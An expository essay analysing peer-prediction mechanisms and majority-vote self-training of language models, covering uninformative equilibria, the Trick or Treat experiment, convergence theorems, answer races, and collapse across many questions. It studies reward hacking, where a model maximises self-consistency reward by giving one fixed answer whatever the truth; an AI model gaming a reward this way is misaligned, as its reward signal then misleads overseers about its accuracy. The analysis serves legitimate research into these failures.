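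*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives the example of a restaurant that satisfies a fixed share of its customers, equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. Under a quadratic scoring rule, customers earn about 0.52 on average if they all report honestly, 0.715 if they all always report satisfaction, and 0.358 if they all always report dissatisfaction. With two possible signals, the standard method has between seven and nine equilibria.

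To make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, Kong and colleagues first choose a scoring rule under which it pays more than any other informative equilibrium. They then fine each rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. A rater's own report has no effect on the fine, so the fine does not change which report is best. But if all the raters always answer A, they are all fined every time. The method needs enough raters that honest ones are rarely unanimous. In a fairly unfavourable case that they calculated, it needed at most 30. With only two raters, the fine would always apply, because a single other rater always counts as unanimous. They note that no version of the method can make honesty pay best with two raters.

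### What agreement can bring out

The organiser needs to know less to use output agreement than to use peer prediction, but output agreement also guarantees less. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out exactly what it can elicit. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two players can both tell dogs from other animals, but only one can recognise a dachshund. When they see a dachshund, it is common knowledge that the animal is a dog, but not that it is a dachshund.

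Each player's information divides the possible states of the world into groups that the player can't tell apart. Common knowledge is the finest division that keeps together any states that at least one player can't tell apart. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to common knowledge, whatever the question and whatever the players know.

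They also prove that no scheme for paying for unverifiable reports can guarantee a strict equilibrium based on finer information without assumptions about how the players' information is related. If one player observes a great deal and the others observe nothing, the others' reports cannot vary with what the informed player sees. A report that is best for the informed player after one observation is therefore also best after every other, so no payment can strictly reward that player for reporting different observations differently.

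For the clear pictures above, the guaranteed equilibrium is "always A", which is useless because the answer doesn't depend on the picture. All four combinations of signals can occur, so neither rater knows for certain what the other saw. Their common knowledge therefore contains only the overall probabilities, which make A the most likely signal. Honesty was also an equilibrium for these pictures, but only because of the particular probabilities, and it stopped being one when the pictures were blurred.

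Waggoner and Chen's other main result is that uninformative equilibria are virtually unavoidable. For any scheme that pays according to reports, if the game has a Nash equilibrium when players have observed nothing, then the game with signals has a matching equilibrium in which everyone ignores their signals. When nobody else's report depends on a signal, a player's own signal doesn't help predict those reports, so the player gains nothing by using it. Exceptions are rare because every game with finitely many players and possible reports has at least one Nash equilibrium, if players may choose at random. The theorem does not determine how much the uninformative equilibrium pays, so a scheme can still compare several questions and pay less for a constant answer.

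Clever players can also start from honest answers and reason their way to an uninformative equilibrium. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players earn 1 if they name the same shape, and the world is in one of three states.

| State | Probability | True shape | What the first player knows | What the second player knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | star | state 1 | state 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | triangle | state 2 or 3 | state 1 or 2 |
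| 3 | 0.25 | triangle | state 2 or 3 | state 3 |

The first player always knows the shape. An honest second player says "star" in states 1 and 2, where a star is slightly more likely, and "triangle" in state 3. When the first player sees a triangle, the second says "star" with probability $0.35/0.60\approx0.58$, so the first does better by saying "star" too. The first player now says "star" in every state, and the second player's best reply is to do the same. Both players then always say "star", even though the shape is a triangle 60% of the time and both are certain it is a triangle in state 3.

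The same reasoning leads to a better outcome when players are asked to report an average and their reward falls with the squared distance between their reports. They then converge on the average that common knowledge implies. This result does not apply to majority voting, which selects the most common answer.

### A test with candy

Equilibrium theory does not predict which equilibrium people will choose. Miller and colleagues had expected honesty to be the natural choice for raters who cannot easily communicate. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this online in *Trick or Treat* (2014), with 1,988 people playing 861 games.

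In the game's story, children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the candies in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player privately receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown then pays everyone according to the reports. In the peer-prediction versions, the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw the payment rule and a summary of earlier reports.

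| Version | Honest play pays | Uninformative play pays | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 for always M&M's, $1.20 for always gummy bears | "Always M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46% of games |
| Three players, equal payments | $0.98 | $1.50 for either constant report | 36% of games ended in "always gummy bears" |
| Four players, identical reports not an equilibrium | about $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for a lone dissenter | No game became honest, and fewer than 5% settled on a lone dissenter |
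| Four players, low pay for identical reports | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game became honest, and fewer than 2% settled on identical reports |
| One player, flat fee | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In both three-player versions, about 5% of games or fewer ended with everyone honest. When the two constant reports paid the same, players seem to have chosen between them based on a small difference in probability. Each player had a 55% chance of receiving a gummy bear, and some explained afterwards that they chose gummy bears because the others were more likely to have them. The four-player versions made identical reports unattractive, but many players then switched to reports close to random. So removing the attractive uninformative equilibrium was not enough to produce honesty.

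These results are strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, but weaker evidence against peer prediction in general. Reporting a candy takes no effort, whereas peer prediction was partly meant to pay for effort. The players on a flat fee also played alone, so payment was not the only difference between the groups. Kong and colleagues add that a real organiser would have reason to tell participants about the honest equilibrium, which nobody did here. A different 2014 experiment found little sign of such coordination, perhaps because its participants had many more reports to choose from.

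### Raters who learn gradually

People may also adjust their behaviour little by little, without working out an equilibrium. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes modelled this in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016). Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology and describe how strategies spread through a large population:

$$\dot x_k=x_k\,(U_k-\bar U).$$

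Here $x_k$ is the share of the population using strategy $k$, $\dot x_k$ is how fast that share changes, $U_k$ is the strategy's expected payment, and $\bar U$ is the population's average payment. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

For the clear pictures, suppose that a share $a$ of raters always says A and the rest are honest. An honest rater with a random partner earns $0.8(1-a)+0.7a$, while a rater who always says A earns $0.7(1-a)+a$. Always saying A earns more when $a$ exceeds 1/4. Although honesty is a strict equilibrium, it would die out in a population that started 74% honest and 26% "always A".

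Shnayder and colleagues found the same kind of drift in their simulations of output agreement. Even when at least half the population began honest, everyone could end up giving the same report. They also fitted models to 325,523 assessments that students in online courses made of each other's work. Schemes that compare several tasks were much more stable than output agreement or the original peer-prediction method.

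Honesty may also be stable only if raters see nothing finer than A or B. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers raters who form a detailed impression but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose essay quality follows a standard bell curve centred on 0, and each grader's impression is that quality plus a personal error drawn from the same curve. The organiser asks for "high" whenever the impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but gives only a 48% chance that another grader's impression is also above 0.1, so output agreement favours "low".

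When graders just above the line switch to "low", the line moves up, and the graders just above the new line have the same reason to switch. The line keeps rising until everyone says "low" about every essay. A line at exactly 0 would be an equilibrium, but even a slight error would start it drifting up or down.

### From raters to sampled answers

In majority-vote training, each sampled response corresponds to a rater. Its final answer is the report, its reward is the payment, and the policy is a strategy that all the samples share. Suppose we draw three samples for a question with two possible answers, and each sample gives the first answer with probability $p$.

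All three samples agree with probability $p^3+(1-p)^3=1-3p(1-p)$, and each then gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, and the average reward in the group is 2/3. The expected reward per sample is therefore

$$\bar r(p)=\big[1-3p(1-p)\big]+\tfrac23\cdot3p(1-p)=1-p(1-p).$$

The reward is lowest, at 0.75, when the two answers are equally likely, and it reaches 1 at both $p=0$ and $p=1$. A model that is right 70% of the time gets the same reward, 0.79, as one that is right 30% of the time.

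With more possible answers and more samples, the average reward is still highest for exactly those policies that give each question one fixed answer, whether or not it is right. Every sample from such a policy matches the majority and gets 1, the highest possible reward. If two or more answers to a question have nonzero probability, some groups of samples will be split and the average will be below 1.

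Ten questions with four options each have $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of answers. A model that always repeats the same set earns the maximum reward for self-consistency, whichever set it is. Only one set is right on every question, while 59,049 are wrong on every question and four choose the same option throughout. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under this reward, but answering every question correctly is equally optimal.

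To separate a constant answer from the other optima, one can measure how much the answer reveals about the question. The standard measure is mutual information:

$$I(\text{question};\text{answer})=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_x\,[H_{\text{ans}}(x)].$$

$H(\text{answer})$ is the entropy of the answers pooled over all questions, and $H_{\text{ans}}(x)$ is the answer entropy for a single question, as defined earlier. When a policy always answers a given question the same way, the last term is zero, so the information equals $H(\text{answer})$. If the policy also gives the same answer to every question, the information is zero. The next table compares four policies on yes-or-no questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes".

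| Policy | Majority-vote reward, three samples | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Coin toss | 0.75 | 50% | 0 bits |

The policy that is always wrong carries as much information as the one that is always right, just as the raters who reversed A and B did, so a high value doesn't mean that the answers are right. Perfect answers can also have a low value. If "yes" were correct for 90% of the questions, they would carry only 0.47 bits.

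### Where the comparison fails

A Nash equilibrium only ensures that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. With clear pictures, a rater who switches to "always A" while the other stays honest earns 0.7 instead of 0.8. But samples from a language model all come from one policy, so every update changes them together. The safeguards of the ESP game would not help here, because they depend on partners being strangers, and two samples from the same model share all its parameters and can coordinate without outside communication.

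A model's samples also all answer the same question, whereas raters see different signals. Honest raters sometimes disagreed because their signals differed, so they earned less than raters who always said A. But a model that reliably finds the right answer to each question already gets a reward of 1, and switching to a constant answer would not increase it.

An unsure model is more like the raters. Each sample contains its own reasoning and may reach a different conclusion, so the reasoning acts somewhat like a private signal. If 70% of samples reach one conclusion and 30% reach another, reporting those conclusions earns an average of 0.79 with three samples, while ignoring the reasoning and always giving the same answer earns 1. The possible gain from ignoring the reasoning is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of samples that reach the first conclusion. It is largest when the model is evenly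 divided and falls to zero as the model becomes certain.

For the same reason, Kong and colleagues' penalty for unanimity is hard to apply to models. It works only if honest raters are rarely unanimous, but a model that can solve a question usually gives the same answer in every sample. The penalty would therefore be heavy on the questions the model answers best.

The people in Gao and colleagues' experiment could study the payment rule and look for a better strategy, and most of those paid a flat fee told the truth anyway. Sampled responses don't choose a strategy or benefit from a reward. Even the maximum reward doesn't change the model if every response in the group gets it.

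Training moves the policy by gradient steps from wherever the model starts, so a run may not reach an uninformative optimum even though one exists. Replicator dynamics describe this process more closely than equilibrium theory does, since $U_k-\bar U$ has the same form as the simplest version of the advantage. But they treat strategies as separate, while updating a language model on one question can also change its answers to others. Where a run ends up depends on which answers lead the early votes and how much each update changes answers to other questions.

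## How a single question becomes fixed on one answer

Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a question in 40% of its responses. Training rewards that answer, and each update makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote. He et al. worked out how fast this happens and where it ends.

### The odds of the majority answer

They start from an objective that weighs the expected reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

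$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As long as the reward stays fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the majority-vote reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the other responses alone, and rescales them all. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds grow by the same factor:

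$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.4$ and $\beta=1$, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. He and colleagues then make the new policy the reference and repeat the step, which raises the probability to 0.83 and then to 0.93. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Training always multiplies the probabilities of two responses that end in the same answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. It ends with the starting model restricted to responses that give the majority answer.

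Resetting the reference makes a large difference when $\beta$ is 1. If the starting model remained the reference, the best policy would stay at 0.64 no matter how long training continued. But Shafayat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the factor $e^{1000}$, so even a fixed reference would barely constrain the policy.

### The convergence theorem

A real update covers only part of the distance to $p^*$. He and colleagues write this as

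$$p_{k+1}=p_k+s_k\,(p_k^*-p_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the fraction of the distance that update $k$ covers. Their theorem makes two assumptions: the majority answer never changes, and its probability rises with every update. It concludes that the probability converges to 1 geometrically, meaning that each update eventually removes a roughly constant fraction of what is left for other answers.

A rise at every update does not guarantee this. The sequence 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, in which each increase is half the one before, rises forever without passing 0.6. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that $s_k$ never falls below some fixed positive minimum. One inequality in that proof is reversed, but the conclusion still holds because a full update removes a larger fraction of the remaining probability as $p$ grows. The fraction at the start (41% in the example) is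 therefore a lower bound for all later ones.

The theorem also implies that each update should multiply the probability remaining on other answers by $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when $\beta=1$. That holds only if every update reaches $p^*$. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to $p^*$, the remaining probability shrinks by only about 6% per update near the end.

The assumption that the majority never changes is more questionable. He and colleagues argue that the most probable answer always wins the vote if the sample is large enough, and that training then makes that answer more probable. They checked this on four problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 responses per vote and 50 updates per problem. The majority answers started with between 6.6% and 15.1% of the responses, never lost their lead, and ended with more than 98.5%.

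But with 1,024 responses, chance has almost no effect on the vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The less likely answer wins the vote about 35% of the time with three responses, 29% with eight and 5% with 64, if a coin toss settles ties. He and colleagues use eight responses by default, but their check uses 1,024, where the assumption is safest.

Another experiment kept the votes fixed by sampling answers to 1,024 questions once and using the resulting labels for all 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. A model can therefore collapse even if its pseudo-labels never change, although reusing old responses for so many updates is far from normal practice.

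### Twenty-five questions trained alone

He and colleagues extend the argument to certainty rewards in what they call a proof sketch. If more probable responses always get higher rewards, each update widens their lead over less probable ones. They acknowledge that self-certainty doesn't meet this condition. Rewards averaged over the length of a response don't meet it either, because a long response can have a higher average than a short one but a far lower joint probability. For such rewards, the argument applies only to comparisons between responses of equal length.

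They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems using one of these length-averaged rewards, the average log-probability of the tokens. Each problem had its own run of 100 passes, with eight responses per pass. They tracked the model's preferred answer by generating a response with the most probable token at every step.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the preferred answer was correct. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The direction seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. In the run that got worse, that response alternated between right and wrong.

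These runs are good evidence that training on one question mostly makes the model more confident in its first choice. They involved no voting, so they can't show how often majority voting would have changed the outcome.

### The average effect of a three-way vote

The theorem treats the winner of the vote as certain. To see what happens when either answer can win, take a question with two possible answers and groups of three responses. Each answer has a score, $z_1$ or $z_2$, and the model gives the first answer with probability

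$$p=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

The gap $z_1-z_2$ is then the logarithm of the odds.

If all three responses agree, nothing changes. If they split two to one, the average reward is 2/3, so each majority response has an advantage of 1/3 and the minority response has one of −2/3. The policy gradient update adds up the advantages for each answer, divides by the group size and multiplies by a step size $\eta$. The majority answer's score rises by $2\eta/9$ and the minority answer's falls by the same amount, which changes the gap between them by $4\eta/9$.

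The first answer wins two to one with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and loses by the same margin with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. The average change in the gap is therefore

$$\frac{4\eta}{9}\Big[3p^2(1-p)-3p(1-p)^2\Big]=\frac{4\eta}{3}\,p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This average change, or drift, is zero at an even split, positive when the first answer leads and negative when it trails. If the correct answer starts at 40% and a wrong one at 60%, the correct answer's share falls on average.

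The drift is strongest when the leading answer has about 79% of the probability. It fades as that answer approaches 100%, because most groups are then unanimous. A question should therefore settle slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One of the four problems in He and colleagues' check followed this pattern. Its majority answer took ten updates to go from 6.6% to 18.5%, rose from 26% to 80% between updates 15 and 20, and gained half a percentage point in the last five updates.

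Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, proved more generally that when each answer has its own score, the most likely answer gains on every other answer on average, for any number of answers and any group size of three or more. A wrong answer with 20% of the probability therefore gains on the others on average if it is the most likely answer.

### How GRPO weights dissent

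GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three responses this only makes the drift about 2.1 times larger, since every split is two to one. In larger groups, the effect depends on the majority's share of the vote, $v$. The rewards have mean $v$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which gives

$$A_{\text{majority}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{dissent}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

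Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive these weights in *JURY-RL*, a method that checks majority answers with a proof system, and use them to explain why majority voting is fragile. They argue that as $v$ approaches 1, the majority's advantage vanishes while the penalty for minority answers grows without limit and suppresses exploration.

In a group of fixed size, however, the penalty can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which it reaches when one answer disagrees with the other $G-1$. This limit is about 2.65 for the groups of eight that Chen and colleagues used, and about 7.94 for a group of 64. The next table gives the weights in a group of eight. Its last column gives the sum of the positive advantages, which always equals the sum of the penalties.

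| Vote | Advantage of each majority response | Advantage of each dissenter | Total for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 3.87 |
| 6 to 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 to 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 to 0 | 0 | no dissenters | 0 |

As the vote becomes more one-sided, the penalty on each dissenting response grows, but the total penalty across them shrinks. Split votes also become rare. If the model gives one answer 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses are unanimous and have no effect. The penalty on a single response could grow without limit only if the group size grew along with the majority. Chen and colleagues are still right that GRPO penalises a lone dissenting response most heavily, even when it is the only correct one.

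### A race between two answers

When two answers are nearly tied, the drift is weak and luck matters more. If the leader has 55% of the probability and three responses vote, an update raises the leader's probability 41% of the time, raises the runner-up's 33% of the time and otherwise changes neither. A few lucky votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the drift then favours it.

Hwang and colleagues calculated how often this happens. They say that a question locks in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them. If $g$ is the gap between the two leading scores at the start, the runner-up wins with probability

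$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. Early votes contribute most to $\bar\sigma$ because the drift magnifies any lead they create. The formula becomes exact as the step size $\eta$ shrinks toward zero.

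For two answers and three responses, $\bar\sigma$ is easy to calculate. Near a tie, the drift enlarges the gap at a rate of 1/6, and the votes add randomness with a variance of 4/27, both in units that remove the step size. Discounting later votes by the growth of the gap gives

$$\bar\sigma^2=\int_0^\infty \tfrac{4}{27}\,e^{-t/3}\,dt=\tfrac49,$$

so $\bar\sigma=2/3$. The table shows the resulting chance that the runner-up wins.

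| Starting probabilities | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 42% | 27% |
| 55% and 45% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 3% | almost 0 |

Smaller steps make the result more predictable because each vote has less influence. Larger groups do too, because the leading answer wins more reliably in them. Neither makes the result more likely to be correct when the leading answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the models that Hwang and colleagues tested, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions. On those questions, smaller steps or larger groups would have reduced the chance of ending on the right answer.

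### When the answers share parameters

In a real network, all the answers' scores depend on the same parameters, so training can't adjust one score alone. An update that lowers the score of a third answer also changes the gap between the top two. The scores of answers ranked third or lower usually fall, and whichever of the top two is more closely linked to them falls too. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover.

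They measure it before training with a kernel, a matrix that records how far an update aimed at one answer's score would move each of the others. From the kernel they calculate $B$, the total spillover into the gap, and a corrected noise level $\bar\sigma_K$:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g+B}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

A negative $B$ raises the runner-up's chances, and if it is larger in magnitude than the gap, the runner-up becomes the more likely answer. The median size of the shift, as a multiple of the noise, was 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 1.12 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When two answers are otherwise equally likely, a shift of 0.73 makes the favoured one win 77% of the time.

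To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues trained these three models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each model, they chose 500 questions with ten options each. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning. In the main experiments, each run trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, on one question until a letter reached 95%.

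Before training started, the researchers simulated each race 2,000 times, using the untrained model's kernel throughout. They judged the resulting predictions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

Across models, optimisers and settings, the simulations scored between 0.117 and 0.159. A logistic regression on the starting probabilities scored between 0.183 and 0.227, even though the researchers had fitted it to outcomes from the same experiments. The scores cover only contested races, in which the simulation gave the leader a 1% to 99% chance of losing.

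The next table compares the simulation with the two formulas. It includes only races where a check before training found that the top two answers should stay ahead of the rest.

| Model | Races | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2,256 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 416 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1,164 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

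Without spillover, the formula is barely better than a coin toss for one of the small models and worse than a coin toss for the other, partly because it can never make the runner-up the favourite. With spillover, it does almost as well as the simulation. Its results are slightly weaker evidence because the researchers calculated the simulation's predictions before training, but not the formula's. They did fix the formula's code before making the comparison.

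The predicted probabilities ranked the races well but were not always accurate as percentages. They were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the 7B model. The two-answer formula also fails when a third answer is close, though the simulation can handle such cases. When the check had flagged a race and at least three letters were close, a third letter won between 31% and 61% of the time, depending on the setting.

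The experiments are also much simpler than ordinary majority-vote training. The possible answers were ten letters, and the objective had no penalty for drift and no limit on the size of an update. With free-form answers and long reasoning, a model can reach the same answer in many ways, and nobody has shown that the same calculation works there. Where it does work, researchers can use it without an answer key to identify which questions are still open, but not which of the leading answers is correct.

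### Correct answers that disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used Zuo and colleagues' method to train three models on competition mathematics and MATH-500. They followed individual problems through full training runs with written reasoning.

Lin and colleagues examined the MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became much less accurate or never did well. At the start of training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training, it won almost none. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on the harder AIME problems. Once accuracy on a problem had fallen substantially, it rarely recovered.

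The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while answers are competing and falls as the votes settle, before average accuracy visibly drops. Computing it requires no labels. But it also falls when votes settle on correct answers, so a low flip rate alone is not a warning sign.

By the end of training, many more problems had got worse than Lin and colleagues counted as learned:

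| Model | Learned, of 500 MATH-500 problems | Degraded, of 500 MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1 | 269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 4 |

The definitions account for some of this imbalance. A problem counts as learned only if accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%. It counts as degraded if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 percentage points. A fall from 75% to 50% therefore counts as degradation, while a rise from 20% to 100% doesn't count as learning. Even so, Llama's accuracy on degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points.

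Llama's figures are also hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy, which Lin and colleagues report rose from 43.9% to 52.1% with training. Given the definitions and the average fall, their breakdown implies a final accuracy of at most about 45%. They measured overall accuracy in separate evaluations, which may explain the difference, but the figure of 269 is somewhat uncertain.

Their intervention, TTRL-Guard, changes training in three ways:

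- It reduces the reward on problems whose majority answer keeps changing.
- While the vote is unstable, it gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
- If a problem was once contested but now has a dominant answer, it skips 70% of the updates on that problem, up to a limit of a quarter of all problems per step.

On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama lost accuracy, including milder losses, fell from 60.2% under ordinary majority-vote training to 28.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 15.8% to 5.4%. Overall accuracy improved less. Averaged over four test sets, it rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain, 54% on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is between two and three more problems out of 30.

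TTRL-Guard mostly preserves answers the model could already find. Llama still learned only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and the share it almost always got wrong barely changed. The method can't distinguish a correct minority answer from a wrong one, so it protects both. Skipping updates can also slow the move toward a correct answer. Lin and colleagues found the method most useful when the model's starting accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and they warn that its settings may need adjusting for each dataset.

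The degraded problems are also difficult to explain by considering each question separately. The model initially answered each one correctly at least half the time, so the correct answer usually started as the majority. The theorem by He and colleagues assumes that such an answer keeps its lead, and the average drift is towards it. Chance can overturn a small lead, but with two answers, three responses and a step size of 0.1, an answer that starts at 80% has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing to the other. A more likely cause is that the model was training on hundreds of problems at once, and updates on some changed its answers to others.

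## How every question comes to receive the same answer

He and colleagues tested whether collapse depends on how many questions a model trains on. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run used 32 questions per step and lasted 600 steps. Runs on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable. In runs on 512 or more, the majority-vote reward rose while its agreement with the gold reward fell. Across three random seeds, training on 32 questions never collapsed and training on 512 always did.

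The stable runs trained far more often on each question. In 600 steps, a model trains on each of 32 questions 600 times, each of 512 questions about 38 times, and each of 16,384 questions about once. Collapse depends on the number of questions, which means that the questions affect one another. If each question settled on its own leading answer independently, accuracy on the training questions would end near the accuracy of the first votes, whatever the size of the set.

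He and colleagues suggest that a small training set leads to local overfitting. They think a model can become certain of 32 answers through small, specific changes, while a large set requires changes that alter its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the run on 32 questions had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the run on 512. But they averaged the divergence over each run's own training questions, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed elsewhere. The small run's steady accuracy on two competition sets outside the training data is better evidence. Their hypothesis doesn't predict where the threshold lies or explain why different questions would end up with the same answer.

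### A parameter that all questions share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation that covers both. It uses a model simple enough to solve, in which every question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and three responses vote. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of "yes" on question $i$. Zero is an even split, 0.5 means that 62% of responses say "yes", and 2 means 88%. Each question's log-odds have two parts:

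$$z_i=u_i+\lambda c.$$

Each question $i$ has its own parameter $u_i$, and all questions share $c$. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $c$ affects each answer. In a language model, $c$ could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

On average, training moves a single question's log-odds in proportion to the drift from the previous section, $F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes". With $Q$ questions and a step size $\eta$, the average change per update is

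$$\Delta z_i=\frac{\eta}{Q}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all questions. The first term is the change in $u_i$. It shrinks as $Q$ grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term is the change in $\lambda c$, and it doesn't shrink, because every question in every batch contributes to $c$. The coupling appears squared because it determines both how much a question moves $c$ and how much $c$ moves every question.

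Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and all questions lean equally toward "yes". With 32 questions, the first term is about three times the second, but with 512, the second is about five times the first. If half the questions lean toward "no" instead, their contributions to $c$ cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* studies a related effect, in which errors on different questions in the same batch cancel.

### When a small push grows

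The cancellation is exact only if the two halves are balanced. Suppose half the questions start at $+0.5$ and half at $-0.5$, and a few chance votes shift all of them 0.1 toward "yes". The first half is now at $+0.6$, where the drift is 0.067 toward "yes". The second half is at $-0.4$, where the drift is 0.047 toward "no". The average drift is 0.010 toward "yes", so the shared parameter moves further in that direction, adding to the initial shift.

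If the questions start at $+2$ and $-2$ instead, the shared parameter moves back after the same push, because the drift toward "no" in one half of the questions (0.084) is larger than the drift toward "yes" in the other half (0.076).

The difference arises because the drift is strongest when the leading answer has about 79% of the probability. Below that point, a question that becomes more certain pulls harder on the shared parameter. Above it, the question pulls less. For a small push $h$, the average drift is approximately $F'(a)h$, where $a$ is the distance of the two halves from an even split. The push therefore changes by $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)h$ per update. It grows when

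$$a<\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$$

and shrinks when $a$ is larger.

### The critical number of questions

The push has only a limited time to grow, because training also makes each question more certain. The distance $a$ increases by $\eta F(a)/Q$ per update and eventually passes 1.32. Dividing one rate by the other gives the growth of the push for each unit that the questions move:

$$\frac{d\ln h}{da}=\lambda^2Q\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

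Integrating from the starting value $a_0$ to 1.32 gives the total growth:

$$\frac{h_{\text{end}}}{h_{\text{start}}}=e^{\lambda^2QL},\qquad L=\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a_0)}.$$

Here $F^*=1/(6\sqrt3)\approx0.096$ is the drift's highest value, reached at 1.32. The step size cancels because it speeds up both processes equally. With more questions, each one settles more slowly but the push grows at the same rate, so the push has longer to build up.

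For a coupling of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, $F(a_0)\approx0.058$ and $L\approx0.51$. The push then grows as follows before the questions become certain enough to resist it:

| Number of questions | Growth of the push |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 times |
| 128 | 1.9 times |
| 512 | 14 times |
| 2,048 | about 37,000 times |

The formula assumes a small push, so the last figure means only that the push becomes large enough to take over.

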